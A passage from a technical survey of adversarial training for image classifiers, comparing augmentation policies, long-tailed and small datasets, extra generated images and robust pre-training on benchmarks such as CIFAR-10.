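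### Balanced subsets with DAJAT

Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on class-balanced subsets of CIFAR-10. They compared DAJAT, which trains on mildly and strongly augmented copies together, with a two-step version of TRADES and AWP. DAJAT raised clean accuracy by 5 to 9 points across subset sizes, and by 8.9 points in the low-data regime. Robust accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 points.

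The average robust gain over all training set sizes was only 1.3 points, which suggests that the gain did not grow as the training set shrank. On the full training set, DAJAT gained 5.4 points in clean accuracy and 2.1 in robust accuracy over the two-step baseline, so the robust gain must have been below 2.1 on at least some subsets. It could still have been above 2.1 on the smallest subset if it was close to zero on the others. Addepalli and colleagues describe the gains as higher in the low-data regime, but the figure they give for that regime is for clean accuracy.

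A gain of 1.3 points seems hard to reconcile with Tack and colleagues' lead of 6.5. One likely reason for the difference is that DAJAT and its baseline both include AWP. If AWP does badly in short runs, it would lower the results of both methods in the DAJAT comparison, but only those of the baseline in Tack and colleagues' comparison.

### Comparing whole datasets

Addepalli and colleagues also compare gains across datasets and conclude that augmentation works best when there are few images relative to the task's complexity. Their main example is Imagenette, where DAJAT gained 4.9 points over TRADES with AWP. Other comparisons are less consistent. The table shows gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points. The AutoAugment row uses results from Li and colleagues.

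| Baseline | Method | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | DAJAT | ResNet-18 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.9 (Imagenette) |
| Two-step training from DAJAT, base augmentation | DAJAT | ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.4 (Imagenette) |
| TRADES with AWP and weight averaging, 200 epochs | DAJAT, 200 epochs | ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 1.7 | – |
| TRADES with AWP and weight averaging, 200 epochs | DAJAT, 200 epochs | Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 1.6 | 3.2 | – |
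| Plain, best checkpoint | AutoAugment alone | Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | – |
| Plain, best checkpoint | AutoAugment with consistency | PreAct ResNet-18 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 (Tiny ImageNet) |

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, but the gain was larger on CIFAR-100 in only three of the six comparisons. The second row is the fairest test of DAJAT's extra views, because both models use the same two-step attack and training schedule. In that row, the gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

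Comparisons between datasets are weaker evidence than experiments that remove images from one dataset, because those keep the classes, image size and test set the same. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and they are harder to tell apart. Imagenette has nearly twice as many images per class as CIFAR-100, and its large gain could come from its small total size, its larger images (128 × 128 pixels in these experiments) or its easily distinguished classes. A gain of one percentage point is also a larger relative improvement when the baseline's robust accuracy is lower. DAJAT's gain of 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 is 8% of the baseline's robust accuracy, while its gain of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 is 3%.

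The results for AutoAugment alone resemble those on the balanced subsets. At the best checkpoint, it raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10, but it raised robust accuracy less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Simpler policies did worse on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class. Cutout and CutMix raised robust accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 0.4 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100.

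The trend is clearer when data is added to CIFAR-10. In Rebuffi and colleagues' first paper, CutMix gained at least 2.9 points at every network size without added data, but helped only large networks when external images were added. Gowal and colleagues found that AutoAugment did more harm after they added 500,000 images. Augmentation thus becomes less useful as real images become plentiful, but it may not keep becoming more useful as the training set shrinks below 50,000 images.

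### Training sets with rare classes

Many real datasets are long-tailed, with many images in a few classes and few in the rest. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) tested seven augmentation policies on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. The largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest had 100, an imbalance ratio of 50. If class sizes shrink by a constant factor from each class to the next, as is usual for this dataset, the total is about 14,000 images.

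They trained with a balanced softmax loss, which keeps the network from favouring common classes:

$$-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training images in class $i$ and $z_i$ is its logit. During training, the loss adds $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ more to the logit of a class with 5,000 images than to that of a class with 100, so the network has to learn higher logits for rare classes to compensate. At test time the classifier uses $z_i$ alone. This loss by itself raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 26.8% to 29.5%, as much as an earlier method that combined it with three other changes.

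Every policy then improved robust accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Policy added | Clean | Robust | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.89 | 31.78 | – |
| AugMix | 67.12 | 32.51 | 0.73 |
| TrivialAugment | 67.14 | 32.62 | 0.84 |
| CutMix | 64.54 | 32.83 | 1.05 |
| MixUp | 65.82 | 32.92 | 1.14 |
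| Cutout | 65.12 | 33.35 | 1.57 |
| AutoAugment | 71.63 | 33.69 | 1.91 |
| RandAugment | 70.86 | 34.24 | 2.46 |

All seven gains are measured against the same baseline, so an unusually bad baseline run would inflate them all. That seems unlikely, because two more baselines trained with smaller attack steps were slightly worse, at 31.3% and 31.2%. Yue and colleagues tuned the strength of RandAugment, Cutout, MixUp and CutMix, which gives those policies an advantage over the untuned ones.

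Yue and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies on balanced data, which had found that augmentation alone did not help. Li and Spratling have since found gains on balanced data too, so the two settings differ only in the size of the gain. AutoAugment's gain was about twice as large on the long-tailed set as on balanced data. It was 1.9 points on this ResNet-18, compared with 0.9 on Li and Spratling's PreAct ResNet-18 with the full CIFAR-10. On a Wide-ResNet-34-10, it was 4.4 points (32.8% to 37.2%), compared with 2.3 in the experiments of Li and colleagues. This is the best evidence that AutoAugment adds more robustness when images are scarce, because each gain was measured by changing only the policy and using AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. However, the long-tailed and balanced results come from different laboratories, which used different losses and training lengths.

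Yue and colleagues also varied the imbalance ratio, using RandAugment on the ResNet-18. The image totals below are again estimates based on a constant factor between class sizes.

| Imbalance ratio | Images, about | Robust, no policy | Robust, RandAugment | Robust gain | Clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,400 | 39.12 | 40.56 | 1.44 | 5.71 |
| 20 | 17,000 | 36.74 | 37.78 | 1.04 | 3.95 |
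| 50 | 14,000 | 31.78 | 34.24 | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 12,400 | 28.01 | 30.00 | 1.99 | 4.82 |

The robust gain was larger on the two smaller, more unbalanced sets, while the clean gain showed no trend. Addepalli and colleagues' subsets showed the reverse pattern. The robust gain does not rise steadily, though, and its peak at a ratio of 50 may be partly due to tuning, since the main experiments used that ratio.

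#### Does variety explain the gain?

Yue and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps by making the training images more varied. They first restricted RandAugment to one operation at a time. Only contrast changes improved on the baseline, and Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize did clearly worse. They then gave RandAugment 2 to 14 randomly chosen operations and repeated each test five times. Robust accuracy rose with the number of operations. Because the operations were chosen at random, small and large sets were equally severe on average, so the rise probably came from variety rather than severity.

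The three harmful operations helped as part of a larger pool. RandAugment reached 32.1% without them, 32.5% to 32.8% with one added back, 33.0% to 33.5% with two, and 34.2% with all three. Rebuffi and colleagues had improved RandAugment on the full CIFAR-10 by removing operations, including Solarize, so an operation that hurts on a large dataset may be worth keeping on a smaller one. Variety does not explain why the gain was larger on long-tailed data, since Li and Spratling found that variety also helps on the full CIFAR-10.

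#### Which classes benefit

Robust accuracy improved in nearly every class, particularly in the five rarest. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of all ten classes, although they had roughly 1,400 training images and trucks had 100, so the number of images was not the only factor. Someone with a limited budget for collecting images should therefore measure robust accuracy for each class first, because the rarest class may not be the weakest.

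Overall accuracy can hide these differences. If one class has 5,000 test images and another has 100, a classifier that never predicts the rare class still scores 98%. *TAET* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy and balanced robustness, which give every class equal weight. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) argues that adversarial training harms rare classes more than ordinary training does, and uses a teacher network trained on a balanced subset to help them. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) adjusts the size of the training perturbation for each class. Both methods could be combined with an augmentation policy, but the combination would need to be tested.

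### Medical and hyperspectral images

Results on small real datasets are mixed. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 ultrasound frames, with 80% of each for training. The method trains on attacked images and penalizes the model when its predictions for the clean, augmented and attacked versions of an image disagree. The study trained five models per method and tested them with PGD-20.

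Their method was more robust than plain adversarial training on the mammograms, but not on the other two datasets. On the X-rays, plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 points better under the stronger attacks, and on the ultrasound frames it was never worse.

The success on mammograms is weak evidence that augmentation helps, because the baseline was poor. Training used a perturbation limit of 0.15, while testing used limits of 8 and above. At most of the tested limits, plain adversarial training was no more than 5 points more robust than ordinary training. The method also never attacks the augmented copies, which it uses only in the consistency penalty. Tack and colleagues found that matching predictions on unattacked views lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which may help explain the poor results on the other two datasets.

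The ultrasound set is also effectively smaller than its frame count, because its frames come from 195 videos, an average of 16 per video. If the noise in frames from one video has a correlation of 0.9, then by the earlier formula for correlated copies, 16 frames are equivalent to about 1.1 independent images. Anyone working with such data should count patients or videos rather than frames, and keep all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

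Zhang and colleagues improved robustness on hyperspectral images with RandAugment, but they also added a clean loss to the training objective. The clean loss probably did not cause the gain, because adding it without RandAugment lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.9% to 61.0% on one dataset and from 77.8% to 36.5% on another. They recommend RandAugment for small training sets because of its variety, not because of measurements at different training set sizes.

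### Vision transformers

Vision transformers respond to augmentation differently from convolutional networks. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that CutMix and MixUp, separately and together, made a ViT-B trained on the full CIFAR-10 more robust without the weight averaging that convolutional networks had seemed to need. RandAugment made it less robust, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the altered images.

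Whether a transformer can be adversarially trained with heavy augmentation may depend on its initial weights. Earlier work had found that such training collapsed unless the augmentation was strengthened gradually. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) combined RandAugment, CutMix, MixUp and random erasing, and avoided the collapse by starting from a well-trained ordinary classifier, even for small models and short runs. Networks that keep the same internal resolution throughout, such as plain vision transformers, still needed longer training to benefit from the augmentation, and the paper extended its runs from 50 to 300 epochs.

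These experiments used large datasets, so they do not measure how the gain changes with training set size. But they suggest that a transformer trained from scratch on a few thousand images, with a strong augmentation policy and a short training schedule, is likely to do badly.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Four problems make the existing results hard to interpret. Each has a direct remedy.

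| Problem | Where it arises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A new loss or training method accompanies the policy | Tack, Addepalli, Martínez-Martínez and their colleagues | Test base augmentation and AutoAugment under the same loss |
| PGD is the only attack | Tack and Martínez-Martínez and their colleagues | Use AutoAttack on the full test set |
| Smaller sets get fewer weight updates | Probably both sets of CIFAR-10 subsets | Fix the number of updates, and repeat some runs with fixed epochs |
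| The baseline has no tuned augmentation | Both sets of CIFAR-10 subsets | Tune Cutout and RandAugment separately at each size |

A suitable experiment could train a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 4,900, 1,500, 500 and 150 images per class. The remaining 100 images per class would be used for tuning and choosing checkpoints at every size. Each seed would draw a new set of nested subsets, which all policies would share.

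| Purpose | Policies | Training | Sizes | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of size | Base, Cutout, AutoAugment, RandAugment | Plain | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| Effect of the loss | Base, AutoAugment | AWP, consistency | 2 (4,900 and 500 per class) | 8 | 64 |
| Effect of short training | Base with AWP, AutoAugment with consistency | 200 epochs | 1 (500 per class) | 8 | 16 |
| Tuning | Four strengths each of Cutout and RandAugment | Plain | 4 | 1 | 32 |

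All policies would be added to base augmentation, and AutoAugment would include Cutout. Every model except those in the short runs would get as much computation as 200 epochs on the full dataset. The consistency runs attack two views of each image, so they would make half as many updates. Li and colleagues' timings imply 5.2 hours per run, so the 240 runs would take roughly 1,200 hours on one A100, or about six days on eight, not counting testing.

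Eight seeds should be enough to detect a change of about 1 point in the gain. The change between two sizes depends on four averages: the policy and the baseline at each size. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{0.5^2}{8}}\approx 0.35 .$$

With this error, a true change of 1 point would be statistically significant in about four out of five such experiments. Results on the smallest subsets may vary more, because each seed draws different images. Eight baseline runs at the smallest size would show whether they do before the rest of the experiment begins.

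The main result would be AutoAugment's gain over tuned Cutout at the best checkpoint. If that gain grows as the training set shrinks, the searched operations help more when images are scarce. Results at the last checkpoint also matter, because a small dataset leaves few images for choosing when to stop training. If AutoAugment with consistency beats AWP by several points in the short runs but not in the long ones, most of the 6.5-point lead came from undertraining.

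One could also use the runs to express the gain as a number of extra training images. Suppose interpolation between the measured sizes shows that a model trained with AutoAugment on 500 images per class is as robust as one trained with base augmentation on 700. AutoAugment then improves robustness as much as 200 extra images per class would, and a user can weigh that against the cost of collecting them.

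The second dataset should be real and have a large test set. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) provides baselines for five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection, with AutoAttack at a limit of 4/255. BreastMNIST is small enough to be realistic, but it has only 156 test images, so the standard error at the reported 64.8% balanced robust accuracy would be nearly 4 points. PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with a baseline of 57.5%, has about 7,000 test images and enough training images to shrink in steps. Flips are also harmless in PathMNIST, whereas mirroring an OrganSMNIST image can make its label wrong because that dataset has separate classes for left and right kidneys.

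## When augmentation is not enough

Adversarial training on fewer than about 200 images can leave a classifier less robust to some attacks, such as a change of lighting, than ordinary training would. Augmentation helps with larger training sets, but additional images usually help more. Li and Spratling's best recipe for CIFAR-10 reached 58.2% robust accuracy on a Wide-ResNet-34-10 without extra images, while a smaller network trained with generated images has reached 67.3%.

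### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied what they call directed attacks, which remove some of the evidence for an image's class but leave the object recognisable. In photographs of birds, the attacker could darken or brighten the bird, or blur it as if it were moving. In CIFAR-10 images, the attacker could black out a 2 × 2 square anywhere.

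The bird photographs came from a version of Waterbirds, a dataset that combines cut-out birds with random backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Clarysse and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, then compared ordinary training with adversarial training that used the same attack as the test.

Under the lighting attack, adversarial training lowered robust accuracy when there were fewer than about 200 training images and raised it when there were more. Under motion blur, it hurt slightly with 20 images but helped with 50. The threshold of about 200 images is therefore specific to the lighting attack, and it was found on an easy two-class task with a network already trained on over a million photographs.

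Early stopping reduced the harm but did not remove it. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, both with early stopping.

To explain the harm, Clarysse and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{standard error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

Standard error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Susceptibility is the share of images on which an attack changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. Adversarial training lowers susceptibility, but with few images it can raise standard error by more than it lowers susceptibility. The table shows this for 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 50 per class, under the black-square attack. Each cell gives the percentage after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

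| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44 → 52 | 50 → 40 | 64 → 66 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 → 53 | 47 → 45 | 62 → 68 |
| VGG-11 | 40 → 48 | 43 → 34 | 55 → 63 |
| VGG-16 | 41 → 50 | 48 → 42 | 60 → 65 |

Susceptibility overstates the benefit of adversarial training because it also counts images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Robust error minus standard error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. For VGG-11, susceptibility fell by 9 points, but this share was 15% after both kinds of training. The network had therefore become more stable only on images that it already misclassified.

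These runs included random flips and crops, so base augmentation did not prevent the harm. Clarysse and colleagues did not test a strong augmentation policy. They suspect that the usual remedies for lost clean accuracy may fail against directed attacks, because every useful feature is vulnerable to such attacks.

### Why few images make directed attacks harder

Clarysse and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can do harm in a simple linear problem. The first of an input's $d$ coordinates is $+r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining coordinates are noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by up to $\epsilon < r/2$.

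With fewer examples than dimensions, a classifier can separate the training set using the noise alone. Let $\gamma$ be the margin it can achieve that way, which is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. The classifier with the largest overall margin weights the real signal and the noise in the ratio $r/2 : \gamma$. Adversarial training moves every example towards the other class by $\epsilon$, so the signal looks weaker and the ratio becomes $(r/2-\epsilon) : \gamma$. The classifier then relies more on noise, which is useless on new examples. Its robust error is

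$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r = 12$, $d = 1{,}000$, 50 examples and a test attack of 4, the error is below 1% after ordinary training and roughly 18% after training against the same attack.

Adversarial training against the usual 8/255 attack is still worth trying on small datasets. An ordinary network's robust accuracy against small changes to every pixel is close to zero, so there is little to lose. With 500 CIFAR-10 images per class, Tack and colleagues reached 41.2% robust accuracy under PGD-100. Adversarial training is riskier when the attack is a black square or a change of lighting, because ordinary networks are already somewhat robust to these and training can make them worse.

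If the main concern is bad weather or lighting, adversarial training may be the wrong tool at any dataset size. In an example from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), who maintain *RobustBench*, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but the effect varies, so the relevant kind needs its own test.

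### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy when images are scarce. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, mainly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually reduced clean accuracy.

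They explain this by treating the attack as augmentation. The network learns from each perturbed image that small pixel changes do not alter the class, which is useful when there are too few examples to learn this otherwise. Clarysse and colleagues found the opposite because their attacks removed evidence for the class. The effect depends on whether the network learns from the perturbations to ignore irrelevant information or information it needs.

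Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, found a similar benefit in particle physics. They cut a training set of about 150,000 simulated collisions to 5,000 and trained a small network to recognise collisions that produced a Higgs boson. They then attacked the training examples once, added the successful attacks to the training set and retrained from scratch. On clean data, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the network scores a random Higgs event above a random background event) rose by about one percentage point, with an improvement in all ten runs.

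This result is only loosely comparable to adversarial training on images. The data were 30 measurements per collision, and the attack limited how much the statistics of the whole dataset could change, rather than how much each example could. The baseline had no added copies, so the result does not show that copies altered by the attack are better than copies altered in other ways.

More data cannot always restore the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. Tsipras and colleagues construct a problem with one robust feature that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and many weak features that together predict it almost perfectly but are easy to attack. Any classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, even with infinite training data. On real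 images, however, additional data has recovered much of the lost clean accuracy.

### How extra images enter training

Extra images usually come without labels. A common procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let it label the extra images. A generator can instead produce images of a requested class.
3. Run adversarial training on batches that mix real and extra images.

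Li and Spratling note that two well-known methods put equal numbers of real and extra images in each batch, which doubles the batch size and the computation. With 5,000 real and 500,000 extra images, this also means that the network trains on each real image 100 times as often as on each extra one. It can still overfit the real images, so the share of extra images needs tuning on small datasets.

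Wrong labels are a greater problem when the classifier that labels the extra images is trained on little data. If the extra images resemble the test set, AutoAugment's error rates in ordinary training imply that a classifier trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images would mislabel about 70,000 of 500,000 extra images, compared with 13,000 for one trained on the full set. With Cutout alone, the classifier trained on 4,000 images would mislabel about 82,000. AutoAugment is therefore useful for labelling extra images, whether or not it helps in the adversarial training that follows.

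### Augmentation compared with extra images

On CIFAR-10, Li and Spratling compared their augmentation policy, IDBH, with two methods that use extra data. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. They list every model as a Wide-ResNet-34-10.

| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | None | 85.90 | 53.42 |
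| IDBH | None | 88.61 | 55.83 |
| IDBH with AWP and weight averaging | None | 89.00 | 58.16 |
| Self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Training with a generator | 10 million generated | 87.00 | 60.60 |

IDBH alone provided a gain of only 2.4 points. Adding AWP and weight averaging raised the gain to 4.7 points, which is about three quarters of the gain from the unlabelled images and two thirds of the gain from the generated ones.

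The comparison overstates how well augmentation does against self-training, because the best recipe without extra images includes AWP and weight averaging, while the self-training result does not include AWP. The self-training result also used a smaller network, which Croce and colleagues list as a Wide-ResNet-28-10. Adding AWP to self-training on this network raised robust accuracy to 60.0%.

Results for the Wide-ResNet-28-10 show how much newer methods can gain from extra data. The first two rows are from Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues, and the others are from the RobustBench list. All figures are percentages.

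| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, base augmentation | 84.9 | 50.8 |
| CutMix with weight averaging | 86.1 | 57.5 |
| Robust pre-training, 2019 | 87.1 | 54.9 |
| Unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Unlabelled images, 2020 | 89.5 | 62.8 |
| Generated images with CutMix, 2021 | 87.3 | 60.7 |
| 100 million generated images, 2021 | 87.5 | 63.4 |
| Images from a better generator, 2023 | 92.4 | 67.3 |

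The best result with generated images is almost 10 points above CutMix without extra data. Some of this gap may come from longer training and other changes to the procedure, but the same group measured CutMix with and without generated images and found that adding them gained 3.2 points. On a PreAct ResNet-18, training with 100 million generated images gave 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 52.5% for IDBH with AWP and weight averaging.

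CutMix helps less when external images are available, so the gains from augmentation and extra images are not additive. Even on the large Wide-ResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix model with external images reached 66.6%, only 0.7 points above Gowal and colleagues' earlier model without CutMix.

All these experiments started with 50,000 labelled images. The unlabelled images came from the larger collection that supplied CIFAR-10, which is unusually convenient. Someone with 2,000 X-rays would need more X-rays from similar machines and patients, not photographs from the internet.

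### Current best results

The highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.7%, from a very large Wide-ResNet-94-16. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.3% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse, a method that modifies the features of a trained network. RobustBench lists the same model at 73.1%, probably because it uses the lowest accuracy found by any reliable attack. This makes 73.7% the safer benchmark. The newest model in the ranking is from 2024.

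CIFAR-100 remains much harder. Its best model has 44.8% robust accuracy and 75.1% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best model reaches 62.1% robust accuracy, but against a weaker attack limited to 4/255.

More data has reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Bunzel lists a clean accuracy of 96.0% for an ordinarily trained Wide-ResNet-28-10. Plain adversarial training reached 84.9% on this network, while the best run with generated images in the table reached 92.4%. This suggests that robustness does not require most of the original 11-point loss.

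The accuracy loss is larger on CIFAR-100. Among models with an exact ordinary counterpart, Bunzel found an average loss of 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. The broader CIFAR-100 comparison gives 17.5 points, but this is too high because it compares the best CIFAR-100 model with a baseline of 95.34%, an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Larger datasets and networks may not bring robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that robust accuracy levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some attacked images also fool people. It also reports that adding generated images helps less when their quality is poor.

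### What a generator can add to a few thousand images

A generator trained only on the available images cannot add independent examples. The Gaussian model from the discussion of sample complexity makes this precise. Suppose a generator estimates a class centre from $n$ real examples and then produces $m$ new ones. The average of the generated examples has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

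in each coordinate. Increasing $m$ removes only the second term. With 500 real examples, a million generated ones still leave the original variance of $\sigma^2/500$. One additional real example would reduce it, so in this model it is worth more than the million generated ones.

Generated images can still help on CIFAR-10 because they reduce robust overfitting: the classifier keeps seeing images that it has not memorised.

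A generator trained on a few thousand images may memorise them and produce near-copies that add little beyond ordinary augmentation. It may also blur the differences between similar classes or omit rare variants, such as an unusual form of a disease. Generating more images cannot correct these faults.

Two checks can reveal the problem before a long adversarial training run:

- **Copying:** For each generated image, find the closest training image in the feature space of a pre-trained network. Do the same for held-out real images. If generated images are much closer to the training set than the held-out images are, the generator is probably copying.
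- **Missing content:** Train an ordinary classifier on generated images alone and test it on held-out real ones. If it does much worse than a classifier trained on the real images, especially in one class, the generated images lack something important.

A generator already trained on a larger collection can add new information. For example, one trained on millions of photographs can produce images of a rare bird in poses and lighting that the small dataset lacks. This works only if the larger collection covers the subject. A generator trained on everyday photographs may represent tissue samples poorly, and its images could look convincing but have the wrong labels.

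### Starting from a robust pre-trained model

Pre-training uses outside images without adding them to the target dataset. The usual procedure is to train a network adversarially on a large dataset, replace its final layer with one for the new classes, and continue adversarial training on the target images at a low learning rate. RobustBench provides many robust models for download.

With very few images, it may be better to train only the new layer. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, so a ten-class task needs about 20,000 new weights instead of the more than 20 million in the whole network. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the final-layer weights for two classes, an attack can change the difference between their scores by at most

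$$\|w_i-w_j\|\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\| .$$

A robust network keeps the second factor small on the images it was trained on. If it also does so on the new images, the final layer gains some robustness. An ordinary pre-trained network lacks this advantage, and Clarysse and colleagues found with bird classifiers that adversarial training on a tiny dataset can do harm even after ordinary pre-training.

Robust pre-training reaches 54.9% on CIFAR-10, a modest improvement over the 50.8% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with plain adversarial training. The two figures come from different laboratories, and CIFAR-10 has enough images for a model to learn many features from scratch. Pre-training should help more when the target set is small, but this result does not measure how much.

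Augmentation can still help after pre-training. AutoAugment, IDBH and AROID all helped a pre-trained vision transformer on Imagenette. But that network was pre-trained on ImageNet, the source of Imagenette's images, so the gains could be quite different on a few hundred images of an unfamiliar subject.

Comparing robust pre-training and AutoAugment directly takes four runs: a random start and a robust pre-trained start, each with base augmentation and with AutoAugment. A mild augmentation policy is also worth testing, because fine-tuning is often short and leaves little time to learn heavily altered images. The ImageNet models in RobustBench are tested against perturbations of up to 4/255, so a network for use at 8/255 must learn to withstand a stronger attack during fine-tuning.

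### Choosing what to try next

The first check is to compare the adversarially trained network with an ordinarily trained one under the attack that matters in practice. If the ordinary network is more robust, the training perturbation is probably removing information that the network needs. A weaker perturbation or ordinary training may then work better.

If adversarial training helps, the next step depends on the robust generalisation gap. If the gap remains wide after tuning the augmentation policy and stopping early, more images are likely to help. If robust accuracy is low even on the training images, a milder policy or a larger network is more promising.

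Relevant unlabelled images are the best option when available, because they contain new examples from the task itself. If there are none, the next option is a robust pre-trained model whose training images resemble the target images, since this usually takes less compute than training a generator. Training a generator from scratch makes most sense when neither is available and the dataset is large enough for the generator to pass the checks for copying and missing content.
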